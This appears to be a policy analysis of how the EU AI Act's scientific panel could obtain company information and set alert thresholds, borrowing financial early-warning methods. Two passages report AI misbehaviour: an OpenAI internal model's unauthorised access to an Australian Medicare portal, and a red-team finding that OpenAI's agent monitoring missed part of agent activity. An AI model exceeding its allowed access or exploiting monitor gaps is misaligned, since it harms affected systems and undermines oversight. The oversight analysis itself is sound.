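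4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company.
5. The rapporteur declares that he or she will use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how it will stay confidential. The AI Office then gives the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two other members, access for a limited time.

Only a rapporteur can ask for company documents, and panel members do not choose the rapporteur. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint one for each task after consulting the chair, but it has no deadline for doing so. Members who suspect a jump could therefore lose days or weeks waiting for an appointment, even if no one refuses them anything.

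The AI Office can also extend the two-week limit by asking for more information at any time before it decides. The panel's request then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, when the two weeks start again. If the AI Office asks on day 13 and the rapporteur takes a week to reply, the decision is due on day 34, and the company has still not received a request. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview in less time than that. The articles don't limit how often the AI Office may ask for more information, and they set no deadline for the Commission to send the request to the company or for the company to answer.

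The AI Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give the panel its reasons. It can also withhold documents the company has already supplied if it sees a foreseeable risk to security or confidentiality. It must report regularly on requests and decisions to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, which should discourage careless refusals. But the articles give the panel no way to appeal. Because its staff is so small, the AI Office is probably more likely to be slow than obstructive.

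A qualified alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of 60 members. If only the rapporteur and two contributors have read the documents, at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not. The regulation does not specify how much the three may tell their colleagues.

The panel could prevent some of these delays by preparing early. It could ask for a rapporteur for each main danger at the start of its term, and draft requests for the indicators it has chosen to follow. It might also vote in advance to authorise a request that takes effect if, for example, a company announces that it is close to one of its own capability thresholds. The articles neither mention nor rule out such conditional votes.

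The panel can also get information without using the procedure. As few as three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside parties, although the conclusions are public and the regulation gives the panel no power to make a company attend. The Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. An alert requires only reason to suspect a risk, so the panel can also send one without company documents and leave the Commission to demand them. The Commission made such demands on its own initiative when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Sending an alert first may often be the quickest option, but it means the panel has to warn before it has seen the best evidence.

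### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

The AI Act requires developers of models in its strictest category to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These reports need no panel vote or necessity test, but they depend on the company noticing the incident and deciding that it is serious. An Australian case shows how long it can take a government to learn of an incident.

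On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the dates. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the message the next day and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September. On 22 September, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details.

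Apparently nobody knew for about eight weeks. OpenAI then knew for almost four weeks before the government did. The agency had the email for twelve days before it asked OpenAI a question.

A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle period. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and outlined changes that included immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Waiting to get the facts right is reasonable, but a rough notice in August is more useful to a panel watching for a jump than a full one in September.

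The first eight weeks of the delay are harder to fix. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products. A request for incident reports in July would have produced nothing about Medicare, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. Only someone able to search the records of the model's activity could have found it earlier. The government caused the last twelve days of the delay, so a panel that relies on an AI Office inbox should make sure that someone checks it.

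### Whistleblowers and government testers

Employees may know about a worrying result well before their company reports it, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But a jump in capability is not in itself a breach, so an employee who discloses one may not be protected. Tips also arrive unpredictably, and one person's account of a test may leave out how it was run. A tip is therefore a good reason to request specific documents, but a weak basis for an alert on its own.

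Government testers such as AISI can examine a model before its public release, and their staff know how to draw out its full abilities. They are probably a panel's most useful source after the companies themselves. However, AISI is a British body with no duty to share unpublished results with an EU panel, and testers who depend on a company's cooperation see only the models it chooses to show them, when it chooses. A standing agreement to exchange trend estimates in confidence would take little effort and would have mattered in February 2026.

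### Outside evaluators inside companies

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. In one of the deeper exercises, from 21 July to 11 August, one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to the company's internal code and documentation, and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

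Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that the monitoring system covered only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. A panel would want to know this figure because a lack of reported incidents means less when the system covers less activity. Nobody could probably have worked it out from published material, or even from the kind of documents that a company hands over on request.

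The exercise has limits as a source of warnings. It covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and the public account appeared three months later. OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim.

Terms of access differ a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, using that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says the team has six researchers, with company laptops,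 office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance.

Anthropic compared this to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is helpful but generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

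For METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a broader rule let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than publishing nothing, but a panel reading the assessment has to take a good part of it on trust.

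OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they may see anything more.

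Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, which put six people inside OpenAI for four months and gave them the right to explain publicly what limited their work. That right may prove important, because by 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to produce a definite finding.

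The most damaging of these terms for a panel is in the Transluce agreement, which bars the group from publishing results about internal-only models, where a jump is most likely to appear. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the evaluators and the company would know about a jump while the AI Office might not. Sending the same unredacted report to the AI Office in confidence would solve much of this problem without making anything public.

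No common rules require this yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator in that kind of joint venture has more to lose from a dispute with the company it evaluates than a bank examiner does.

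### Confidentiality and what standing access should include

The companies have a serious case for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A description of how a model breaks into networks could show attackers how to do it. Training methods that leak to a competitor could also speed up the progress that worries the panel. And a panel of 60 people with other jobs, spread over some thirty countries, would find it hard to keep a secret.

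But these arguments apply mainly to publication and wide circulation. They are much weaker against showing the material to a few named people who have signed confidentiality declarations and read it on a secure system, both of which the Implementing Regulation already requires. The ESRB usually uses aggregate figures, but these would not work well here. So few companies train the most advanced models that an average would either hide the one result that matters or reveal whose it was. The High-Level Group made a related point about finance, where the turmoil of 2023 showed that distress can start with a single institution.

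A panel that had to justify every request from the beginning would still be too slow, so a small group of its members needs standing access. At a minimum, that would have to include:

- a list of the most capable models in internal use, with the date each came into use and what systems it can reach
- results on an agreed set of tests at fixed points during training and before wide internal use, including partial progress on tasks that no model can yet finish
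- the share of agents' activity that the company monitors, and the right to have qualified evaluators search the underlying records
- a first notice of any suspected break-in or escape within days, even if the company is still investigating
- permission to give the rest of the panel a conclusion and a level of confidence, and to state publicly when a company has withheld something important.

Test results are the most useful information for spotting a jump, and companies already produce many of them for their own decisions. Searching activity records is more intrusive and more expensive, and the panel could reasonably leave that work to embedded evaluators who report to the AI Office.

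The EU Scientific Panel would probably need either the companies' agreement or a change in the law to get standing access to company information. Articles 15 to 17 provide for individual requests tied to a particular task. The AI Act also excludes research models that are not yet on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot ask about them. Voluntary agreements would be quicker to arrange, but a company can narrow them just when its results become alarming.

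## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Even a panel with early and reliable data must decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. Economists have studied this problem closely since the currency crises of the 1990s. Their methods work for any indicator that tends to rise before an event, but their results show how often even a good indicator is wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In any period, a warning system either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the event either follows or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

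| | The event follows | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates summarise how well the system performs. The hit rate (H) is the share of pre-event periods in which the system raised an alarm, calculated as hits / (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of quiet periods in which it raised an alarm, calculated as false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).

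An indicator's values before an event usually overlap with its values in quiet times, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better indicator.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 BIS article by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, shows this trade-off for Britain. It uses a measure of how far lending has risen above its long-run trend, and counts an alarm as correct if a crisis follows within three years. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, the measure gave a signal before the crises that began in 1991 and 2007, the only two British crises in the data, but also gave some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 points the measure misses the 2007 crisis. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. With two crises,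 the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the apparent precision of these thresholds means little for Britain alone. The economists therefore pooled data from many countries, which an AI panel cannot do.

### The signals approach

The standard method comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, which appeared in an IMF journal in 1998. It has five steps:

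1. Define the event. A currency crisis is a month in which a weighted average of the currency's fall and the loss of foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean.
2. Choose indicators that may behave unusually beforehand. Kaminsky and her colleagues used 15 monthly series, including exports, the real exchange rate and share prices.
3. Give each indicator a threshold, expressed as a percentile of each country's own history.
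4. Count a signal as good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and as noise if none does.
5. Choose the percentile that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

Setting the threshold as a percentile adjusts for countries whose figures are always more volatile. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a study for the US Federal Reserve, gives the example of a 25% loss of reserves. With the same percentile threshold, that loss would count as a signal in Korea or Thailand but not in Mexico, where such swings were more common.

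The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate:

noise-to-signal ratio = F / H

An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and lower is better. Berg and Pattillo (1999) re-estimated the model at the IMF in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* and found a ratio of 0.25 for the real exchange rate and 1.59 for share prices. Share prices therefore signaled more often in quiet times than before crises.

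A serious weakness of this ratio is that it can favour indicators that rarely give a signal. Suppose one indicator has a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, while another has rates of 80% and 16%. The ratio is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the method ranks the first one higher even though it misses nine out of ten dangerous periods. Edison found a milder case of this in real data. The real exchange rate had the best ratio of all her indicators but ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises it signalled at least once beforehand. It had been too high for long periods before some crises, and so gave many good signals, but it gave none before many others.

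Berg and Pattillo also tested the method on data not used to set its thresholds. They combined the indicators into an estimated probability of crisis and checked how well it would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. Of 460 monthly observations, 122 fell in the two years before a crisis. With an alarm cutoff of 50%, the model raised only six alarms. Five were correct, but it missed 96% of the pre-crisis months. With a cutoff of 25%, it raised 83 alarms and caught 25% of those months, but 63% of the alarms were false.

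At the lower cutoff, crises followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm, so the model was better than guessing but still far too unreliable to trigger action automatically. An AI panel should expect a similar drop in performance when it goes from explaining past jumps to predicting new ones.

### Comparing indicators and weighing errors

Each threshold gives an indicator a different hit rate and false-alarm rate, so comparing two indicators at one threshold each can mislead. Economists therefore plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a useless one. It equals the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis period than in a randomly chosen quiet one.

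The AUC measures how well an indicator separates the two kinds of period, but it does not tell anyone where to set the alarm. That depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, express this judgement as a loss function:

Loss = θM + (1 − θ)F

Here M is the miss rate, or 1 − H, and F is the false-alarm rate. The weight θ (theta), between 0 and 1, expresses how much the policymaker minds misses compared with false alarms. At 0.5 the two rates count equally, and above 0.5 misses count more. The best threshold is the one with the smallest loss.

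Alessi and Detken then ask whether the indicator is worth consulting at all. A policymaker who never warns has a miss rate of 1 and no false alarms, so the loss is θ. One who always warns has a loss of 1 − θ. The better of these two policies is the benchmark:

Usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − Loss

They tested 89 indicators on costly asset price booms in 18 rich countries. With θ at 0.5, the best indicator was a global measure of private credit. It gave a signal in 82% of the quarters shortly before such a boom and in 32% of the others. Its loss was 0.25 against a benchmark of 0.5, a substantial gain. With θ at 0.2, the best indicator gave a signal in only 38% of the quarters shortly before a boom and had a usefulness of 0.03. A policymaker who strongly dislikes false alarms therefore does almost as well by never warning.

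The two economists thought that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, at least before 2008. A central bank can respond to a crash by cutting interest rates and lending freely, but it will face public anger if it ends a boom because of a false alarm. Even a correct warning may bring criticism, because the public doesn't see the crash it prevented. An AI panel will feel the same pressure to stay quiet but has less reason to give in, because there is no similar remedy for a stolen model or an attack on a hospital.

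θ is easy to misread because it weighs error rates rather than individual errors. If 5% of quarters are dangerous, there are 19 quiet quarters for each dangerous one, so setting θ at 0.5 treats one missed dangerous quarter as 19 times as bad as one false alarm. Panel members who agree on "equal weight" may not realise how strong a preference they have chosen.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap is probably the most thoroughly tested warning indicator in finance. It compares the total borrowing of households and non-financial companies, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. If borrowing is 170% of GDP and the trend is 158%, the gap is 12 percentage points. The indicator is based on the idea that when credit grows much faster than the economy for several years, it often ends in bad loans.

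The BIS estimates the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If y is the credit ratio, τ the trend and t the quarter, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The part before λ (lambda) penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the part after it penalises a trend whose slope keeps changing. A larger λ therefore gives a smoother trend. Economists studying ordinary business cycles set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and λ rises with the fourth power of cycle length, so 1,600 × 4⁴ gives roughly the 400,000 that the BIS uses. The filter is one-sided, so the trend for 1998 uses only data up to 1998, as a policymaker at the time would have had no later data.

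Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, tested the credit-to-GDP gap on 34 banking crises in 42 economies. Its AUC was 0.70 three years before a crisis and 0.76 one year before. An AUC of 0.76 means that the gap was higher a year before a crisis than in a random quiet quarter about three times out of four. That is good for a single indicator, but a threshold low enough to catch 91% of crises a year ahead also raised false alarms in about two thirds of quiet quarters.

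The BIS usually aims lower. Aldasoro and colleagues look for the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises, which is how they arrived at 9 points. Without the two-thirds minimum, the lowest ratio could belong to an indicator that almost never gives a signal.

Since 2010 the Basel III rules on bank capital have used the gap as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must build up in good times and regulators can release when losses arrive. In the Basel Committee's guide, the buffer starts when the gap passes 2 points and rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. National authorities are supposed to use their judgement too, so the gap doesn't set the buffer automatically. The gap is a guide only to building the buffer up. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring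 countercyclical capital buffers*, found that market measures such as credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) were better at showing when to release it.

### The dispute over the trend

The econometrician James Hamilton argued in 2017 that nobody should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter. It can create patterns absent from the original data, it behaves differently at the end of a series than in the middle, and the usual values of λ conflict with the statistical theory behind it. The problem at the end of the series matters most for warnings, because the latest quarter is always the end. Hamilton would instead predict today's ratio from its values about five years earlier and treat the prediction error as the gap.

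Because the gap is based on credit divided by GDP, it also widens when GDP falls, even if nobody borrows more. This could lead regulators to tighten in a recession. The credit-to-GDP ratio jumped in many countries in 2020 because the pandemic had cut output.

The gap showed another weakness after 2008. A long boom pulls the trend up, and the trend stays high after lending collapses. SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due*, by economists at a research centre for Asian central banks, warns that the estimated trend depends heavily on the distant past and that the effects of a break in the data can take 20 years to disappear. Britain's gap fell far below zero after the crisis and was still negative in 2017. The Bank of England still raised its buffer above zero that June, which an automatic rule based on the gap would have prevented.

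Economists at the BIS accept most of these criticisms, but they reply that no theory defines excessive credit, so measures should be judged by how well they predict crises. In Drehmann and Yetman's comparison, the standard gap had an AUC of 0.76 one year ahead and Hamilton's method had 0.64. Hamilton's method did very well when they estimated it from the whole period, but that required data from after the crises it was supposed to predict. A later BIS paper, *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020), found that Hamilton's method slightly outperformed the standard gap if all countries shared the same coefficients, but the improvement amounted to about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

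A much simpler measure, the change in the credit ratio over five years, had an AUC of 0.74. This fits the finding of Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, that the filtered gap is nearly the same as the plain change over 16 quarters. The choice of filter therefore seems to matter less than the length of the argument suggests. (It has not ended. EFSD's *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), from a Eurasian stabilisation fund, proposes yet another version for emerging markets.)

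The BIS reply is convincing on prediction up to 2017. It is weaker on the problem of a boom inflating the trend, because 15 of the 34 crises came after 2000 and many of those were part of the same upheaval in 2008, so they are not 15 separate tests.

An AI panel could face the same problem quite soon. If it updates its trend to include a year of very fast progress, its baseline will rise, and the next jump of equal size may not trigger an alarm. Keeping the old baseline beside the new one would at least make the shift visible.

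### The base rate in an AI example

Suppose a dangerous jump in AI capability occurs in 5% of quarters, and the panel's test detects 80% of these jumps but also raises a false alarm in 10% of quarters without one. These numbers are invented, but such a test would be better than most in finance.

In ten years there are 40 quarters, of which two contain a jump and 38 are quiet. The test can be expected to produce 1.6 true alarms (80% of 2) and 3.8 false ones (10% of 38). The chance that any given alarm is right is

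(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Most of the alarms are false because quiet quarters are so common, even though the test is wrong in only a tenth of them. An alarm still raises the probability of a jump from 5% to 30%, and silence lowers it to about 1.2%, so the test is informative either way.

The panel could add a second test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first's. It could then wait for both tests to fire before raising an alarm, or raise one when either fires.

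| Rule | Jumps caught | Chance that an alarm is right | True alarms in ten years | False alarms in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 30% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Both tests must fire | 64% | 77% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Either test is enough | 96% | 21% | 1.9 | 7.2 |

Requiring both tests to fire makes alarms much more reliable, but it misses more than a third of the jumps. The 77% figure also depends heavily on the tests' false alarms being independent. Suppose the second test also gives a false alarm in half of the quarters when the first one does, perhaps because both use the same faulty test environment. If both tests still fire for 64% of jumps, a double alarm is right only about 40% of the time. A second group running the confirming test should therefore use its own software as well as fresh tasks.

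The base rate matters as much as the quality of the tests. If jumps occurred in only 1% of quarters, an alarm from the single test would be right about 7% of the time. If they occurred in 20%, it would be right two-thirds of the time. Two experts who agree completely about a test result could therefore still disagree about whether it probably means a jump, because they assume different base rates.

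### When a warning is worth its cost

A 30% chance of being right sounds like a poor reason to warn, but it can be a very good one. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss that a warning would avert, and C the cost of warning. Without a warning, the expected loss is p × L. With one, society pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Warning is the better choice when

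C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × e × L > C

Suppose the loss would be 50 billion euros, and a warning would cost 1 billion and avert a fifth of the loss, so e is 0.2. The warning would save 10 billion if the danger is real, so the panel should warn whenever p, the probability that it is real, is above 1/10, or 10%.

About nine in ten warnings issued just above that threshold will be false, but they will still be worth issuing, because ten warnings cost 10 in total and the one that is right saves 10. A single alarm in the example has a 30% chance of being right, so it is worth about 3 and costs 1. A panel that waited until it thought a jump was more likely than not would set its threshold five times too high.

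The same arithmetic helps the panel decide whether to wait for a second test to confirm the original one. If the original test has fired and the second has not, the probability of a jump falls to about 8.6%, slightly below the threshold, so the panel should stay silent. When waiting does no harm, it has an expected net benefit of 2.06 per alarm from the original test, compared with 1.96 for warning immediately.

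That advantage is tiny, and it disappears if waiting reduces the share of the loss that a warning can avert from 20% to 19%. But the result depends on the cost of warning. If that cost is 2 instead of 1, waiting is better unless the delay cuts the avertable share to about 13%. In a field where competitors can match a new model within weeks, a panel should generally wait for confirmation only if the cost of warning is high or the confirming test is fast.

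Recession forecasters face the same choice. Some expect a recession after an index of leading indicators falls for two consecutive months, and others require three. The Kansas City Fed's *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?* notes that the three-month rule should give fewer false signals but gives less advance notice.

Different kinds of warning have different costs, and therefore different thresholds. With the same loss and the same avertable share, a public alarm that costs 5 requires a probability of 50%, while a confidential question to the AI Office that costs 0.1 requires only 1%. The private question will usually avert less of the loss, which raises its threshold somewhat, but it can still make sense at a much lower probability than a public alarm. The cost of a public alarm should include any damage a false one does to the panel's credibility.

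### The numbers that nobody has for AI

Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers cannot precisely weigh missed banking crises against false alarms, because experience of the costs and benefits is too limited. This is even harder in AI, where almost every number in the formula is a guess.

The base rate is unknown because there are few past jumps and no agreed list of them. The hit rate is hard to measure for the same reason, since it is the share of jumps that the panel's rule catches. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. A panel can run its rule on past quarters that most experts consider quiet and count how often it triggers an alarm, although a few years of data will give only a rough figure.

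The loss is probably the most uncertain input of all, and it strongly affects the threshold. With e at 0.2 and C at 1, a loss of 5 gives a threshold of 100%, so the panel would need to be certain, while a loss of 500 gives a threshold of 1%. Suppose members think a loss of 5 is nine times as likely as a loss of 500. The average loss is then 54.5, which gives a threshold of about 9%, but nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely loss of 500. Someone who thought that loss half as likely would get a threshold of about 17%.

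The share of the loss that a warning can avert depends on what its recipients can still do. It may be large if the AI Office can make a company delay a release, or if hospitals can repair their software in time, but close to zero if a thief already has the model. Regulators could partly estimate this share by rehearsing their response. The direct cost of a warning is the easiest to estimate because it is mostly staff time, delayed products and emergency work.

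Because these estimates are so weak, a panel shouldn't present a calculated threshold as a scientific result. It can instead use the formula in reverse. If an alarm has a 30% chance of being right, a warning is worthwhile when the harm it would avert is more than about 3.4 times its cost. Members may agree that the harm is far above or below that multiple even if they can't agree on a figure for the harm or the cost. If they think it is close to the multiple, the expected gain from warning is small either way, so the decision matters less.

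### What fixed triggers can do

A trigger is a result that the panel agrees on beforehand as a reason to act, such as a rise of 2.5 standard deviations above trend on either of two named cyber tests. Agreeing on the trigger early saves time, keeps members from picking the most alarming chart afterwards, and makes it harder for a company or government to persuade the panel that a result is an exception.

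The panel can also estimate a fixed trigger's false-alarm rate and announce it in advance. If ministers expect three or four false alarms in ten years, they have less reason to regard the first one as a failure.

A precise threshold still depends on someone's guess about how bad a missed warning would be, and writing the threshold down does not improve that guess. Triggers also cover only the dangers that the panel has thought of. A jump in a skill that nobody measures will not set off a trigger, so members must remain free to warn without one.

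Berg and Pattillo point out that a successful warning system may also stop working once it is public, because governments and lenders change their behaviour in response. If a government sees the signal and prevents the crisis, the system will appear to have been wrong, even though this is the best possible result. In AI, a company could train its model on the published tests or stop just below the threshold. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing the general rule and keeping the test tasks secret.

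Triggers also go out of date. METR's revisions changed its estimates for some models by half or more, although the models had not changed, so a threshold set on the old scale would have meant something different on the new one. A panel therefore needs to recalculate its triggers whenever a test changes, preferably before it sees the next model's results.

Financial regulators have mostly settled on using triggers to support their judgement. *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, by the BIS economists Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), defends the credit gap by arguing that many critics misunderstand it, because it is only a common reference guide for decisions about banks' countercyclical capital buffers. But an authority can always find a reason to ignore a guide. An AI panel could reduce this problem by requiring its members, once a trigger fires, to decide by a fixed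 date whether to warn, and to record their reasons if they choose not to.

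## Deciding within the panel

Once a trigger fires, or a member becomes suspicious without one, the panel has to combine its members' private opinions into one decision. Two panels with the same evidence and opinions can decide differently because they count votes differently, or because the warning would embarrass some of the members voting on it.

### The ESRB's General Board

The ESRB's General Board decides whether to warn. The 2010 text of the founding regulation on EUR-Lex gives the board 37 votes when there are 27 member states, and central bankers hold at least 29 of those votes.

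Some voters may therefore be judging their own work. In many EU countries the central bank helps to set limits on mortgage lending or the capital that banks must hold, so a warning about a country's housing market is partly a comment on what its central bank governor has done. Article 7 requires members to act only in the interest of the EU as a whole, to take no instructions and to hold no position in the financial industry. It does not require governors to step aside when the board discusses their own country.

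According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the European Central Bank (ECB) saw very little room to reduce the board's membership and argued that all macroprudential decision-makers should take part. This argument has some merit, since a governor who has helped to adopt a warning will find it harder to dismiss. But the board's size probably slows its decisions. The legal scholar Myklebust, in *The Legitimacy of the European Systemic Risk Board*, calls the ESRB's decision-making procedures "cumbersome and long-winded".

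Under Article 10, the board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, and the chair breaks a tie. The board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or to make a warning public. At least two-thirds of the voting members must attend. If 25 of the 37 attend, 13 of them can adopt a warning, but publishing it takes 17 votes if everyone votes. A narrow majority can therefore warn in private but not in public, which makes sense because a false alarm does more harm when it is public.

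If too few members attend a meeting, the regulation also allows the chair to call an extraordinary meeting that needs only a third of them, where seven votes out of 13 would be enough for a warning. A third of the voting members can also demand an extraordinary meeting, so a worried minority can force a discussion even if it lacks the votes for a warning.

Scientists have a small formal role in the ESRB. The Advisory Scientific Committee consists of the chair of a separate technical committee and 15 experts, whom the General Board chooses from a list proposed by the Steering Committee. It gives advice when the ESRB's chair asks. Its chair and two vice-chairs sit on the General Board and hold three of the 37 votes. The Steering Committee, which prepares the board's meetings and reviews its documents, has 14 seats. Central bankers hold at least seven of them, and the scientists hold one.

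The scientists' main freedom is to publish under their own name. In 2014 the committee's report *Is Europe Overbanked?* argued that the continent's banking system had grown too large. A board of central bankers would have found it hard to say that in a formal warning.

### Outside members in London and a Treasury chair in Washington

Britain gives outsiders a larger share of the votes. The Financial Policy Committee normally has 12 voting members: six Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, and five external members appointed by the finance minister. The external members hold 42% of the votes, compared with 8% for the scientists on the ESRB's board. They cannot outvote the officials, but the law requires the chair to seek consensus wherever possible, and the committee votes only when that fails. So an external member who disagrees can at least make the others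 debate the objection.

The US council has no outside scientists. Nine of its ten voting members run federal departments or agencies, and the tenth is an insurance expert appointed by the president. The council can place a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision only if two-thirds of the voting members agree, including the Treasury secretary. The secretary, a politician, can therefore block the council's strongest measure even if the other nine members want it.

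The council applied that measure to four large firms in 2013 and 2014, and by the end of 2018 none was still subject to it. One had shrunk and another had won in court, but the council released the other two, AIG and Prudential, after a change of administration. Supporters of the releases argued that those two firms had also become less dangerous. Still, a warning body chaired by a minister will struggle to show that an election did not change its judgement.

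Members of the EU Scientific Panel recommend a chair from among themselves by simple majority, and the European Commission makes the appointment. The Commission's Implementing Regulation gives the chair no veto over an alert.

### Thirty-one votes out of sixty

The regulation sets no minimum number of members for preparing an alert, but sending one requires the support of "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel". This appears to mean 31 votes in favour, however many of the 60 members take part, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The ESRB instead counts a majority of those present.

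| Members taking part | Share of them who must vote for the alert |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 45 | 69% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 35 | 89% |
| 30 | No alert possible |

Suppose the danger is real and each member who takes part has a 70% chance of recognising it, independently of the others. If all 60 take part, the chance that the panel issues the alert is more than 99%. If only 40 do, it falls to about 20%, even though the members are just as good at judging the evidence. Under the ESRB's rule, the same 40 people would have a more than 99% chance of issuing the alert. Real members would not judge independently, because they read the same test results, but low attendance would still make an alert much less likely.

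Low attendance is quite likely. Members have other jobs, sit in a personal capacity and cannot send a substitute, and an urgent vote could easily fall in August. A member who must stay out of a vote because of a conflict of interest also seems to count against the alert. If six members do so, the other 54 still need 31 votes.

The panel's rules of procedure could reduce the problem. The regulation requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Absent members would then count as consenting. But it is doubtful whether silence can count towards a majority of all members, and a company fighting the consequences of an alert would probably raise the point in court. A remote ballot that stays open for two days would be safer.

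### Secretariat, rules of procedure and pay

The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest. The ESRB's secretariat, by contrast, takes direction from the ESRB's own chair and Steering Committee.

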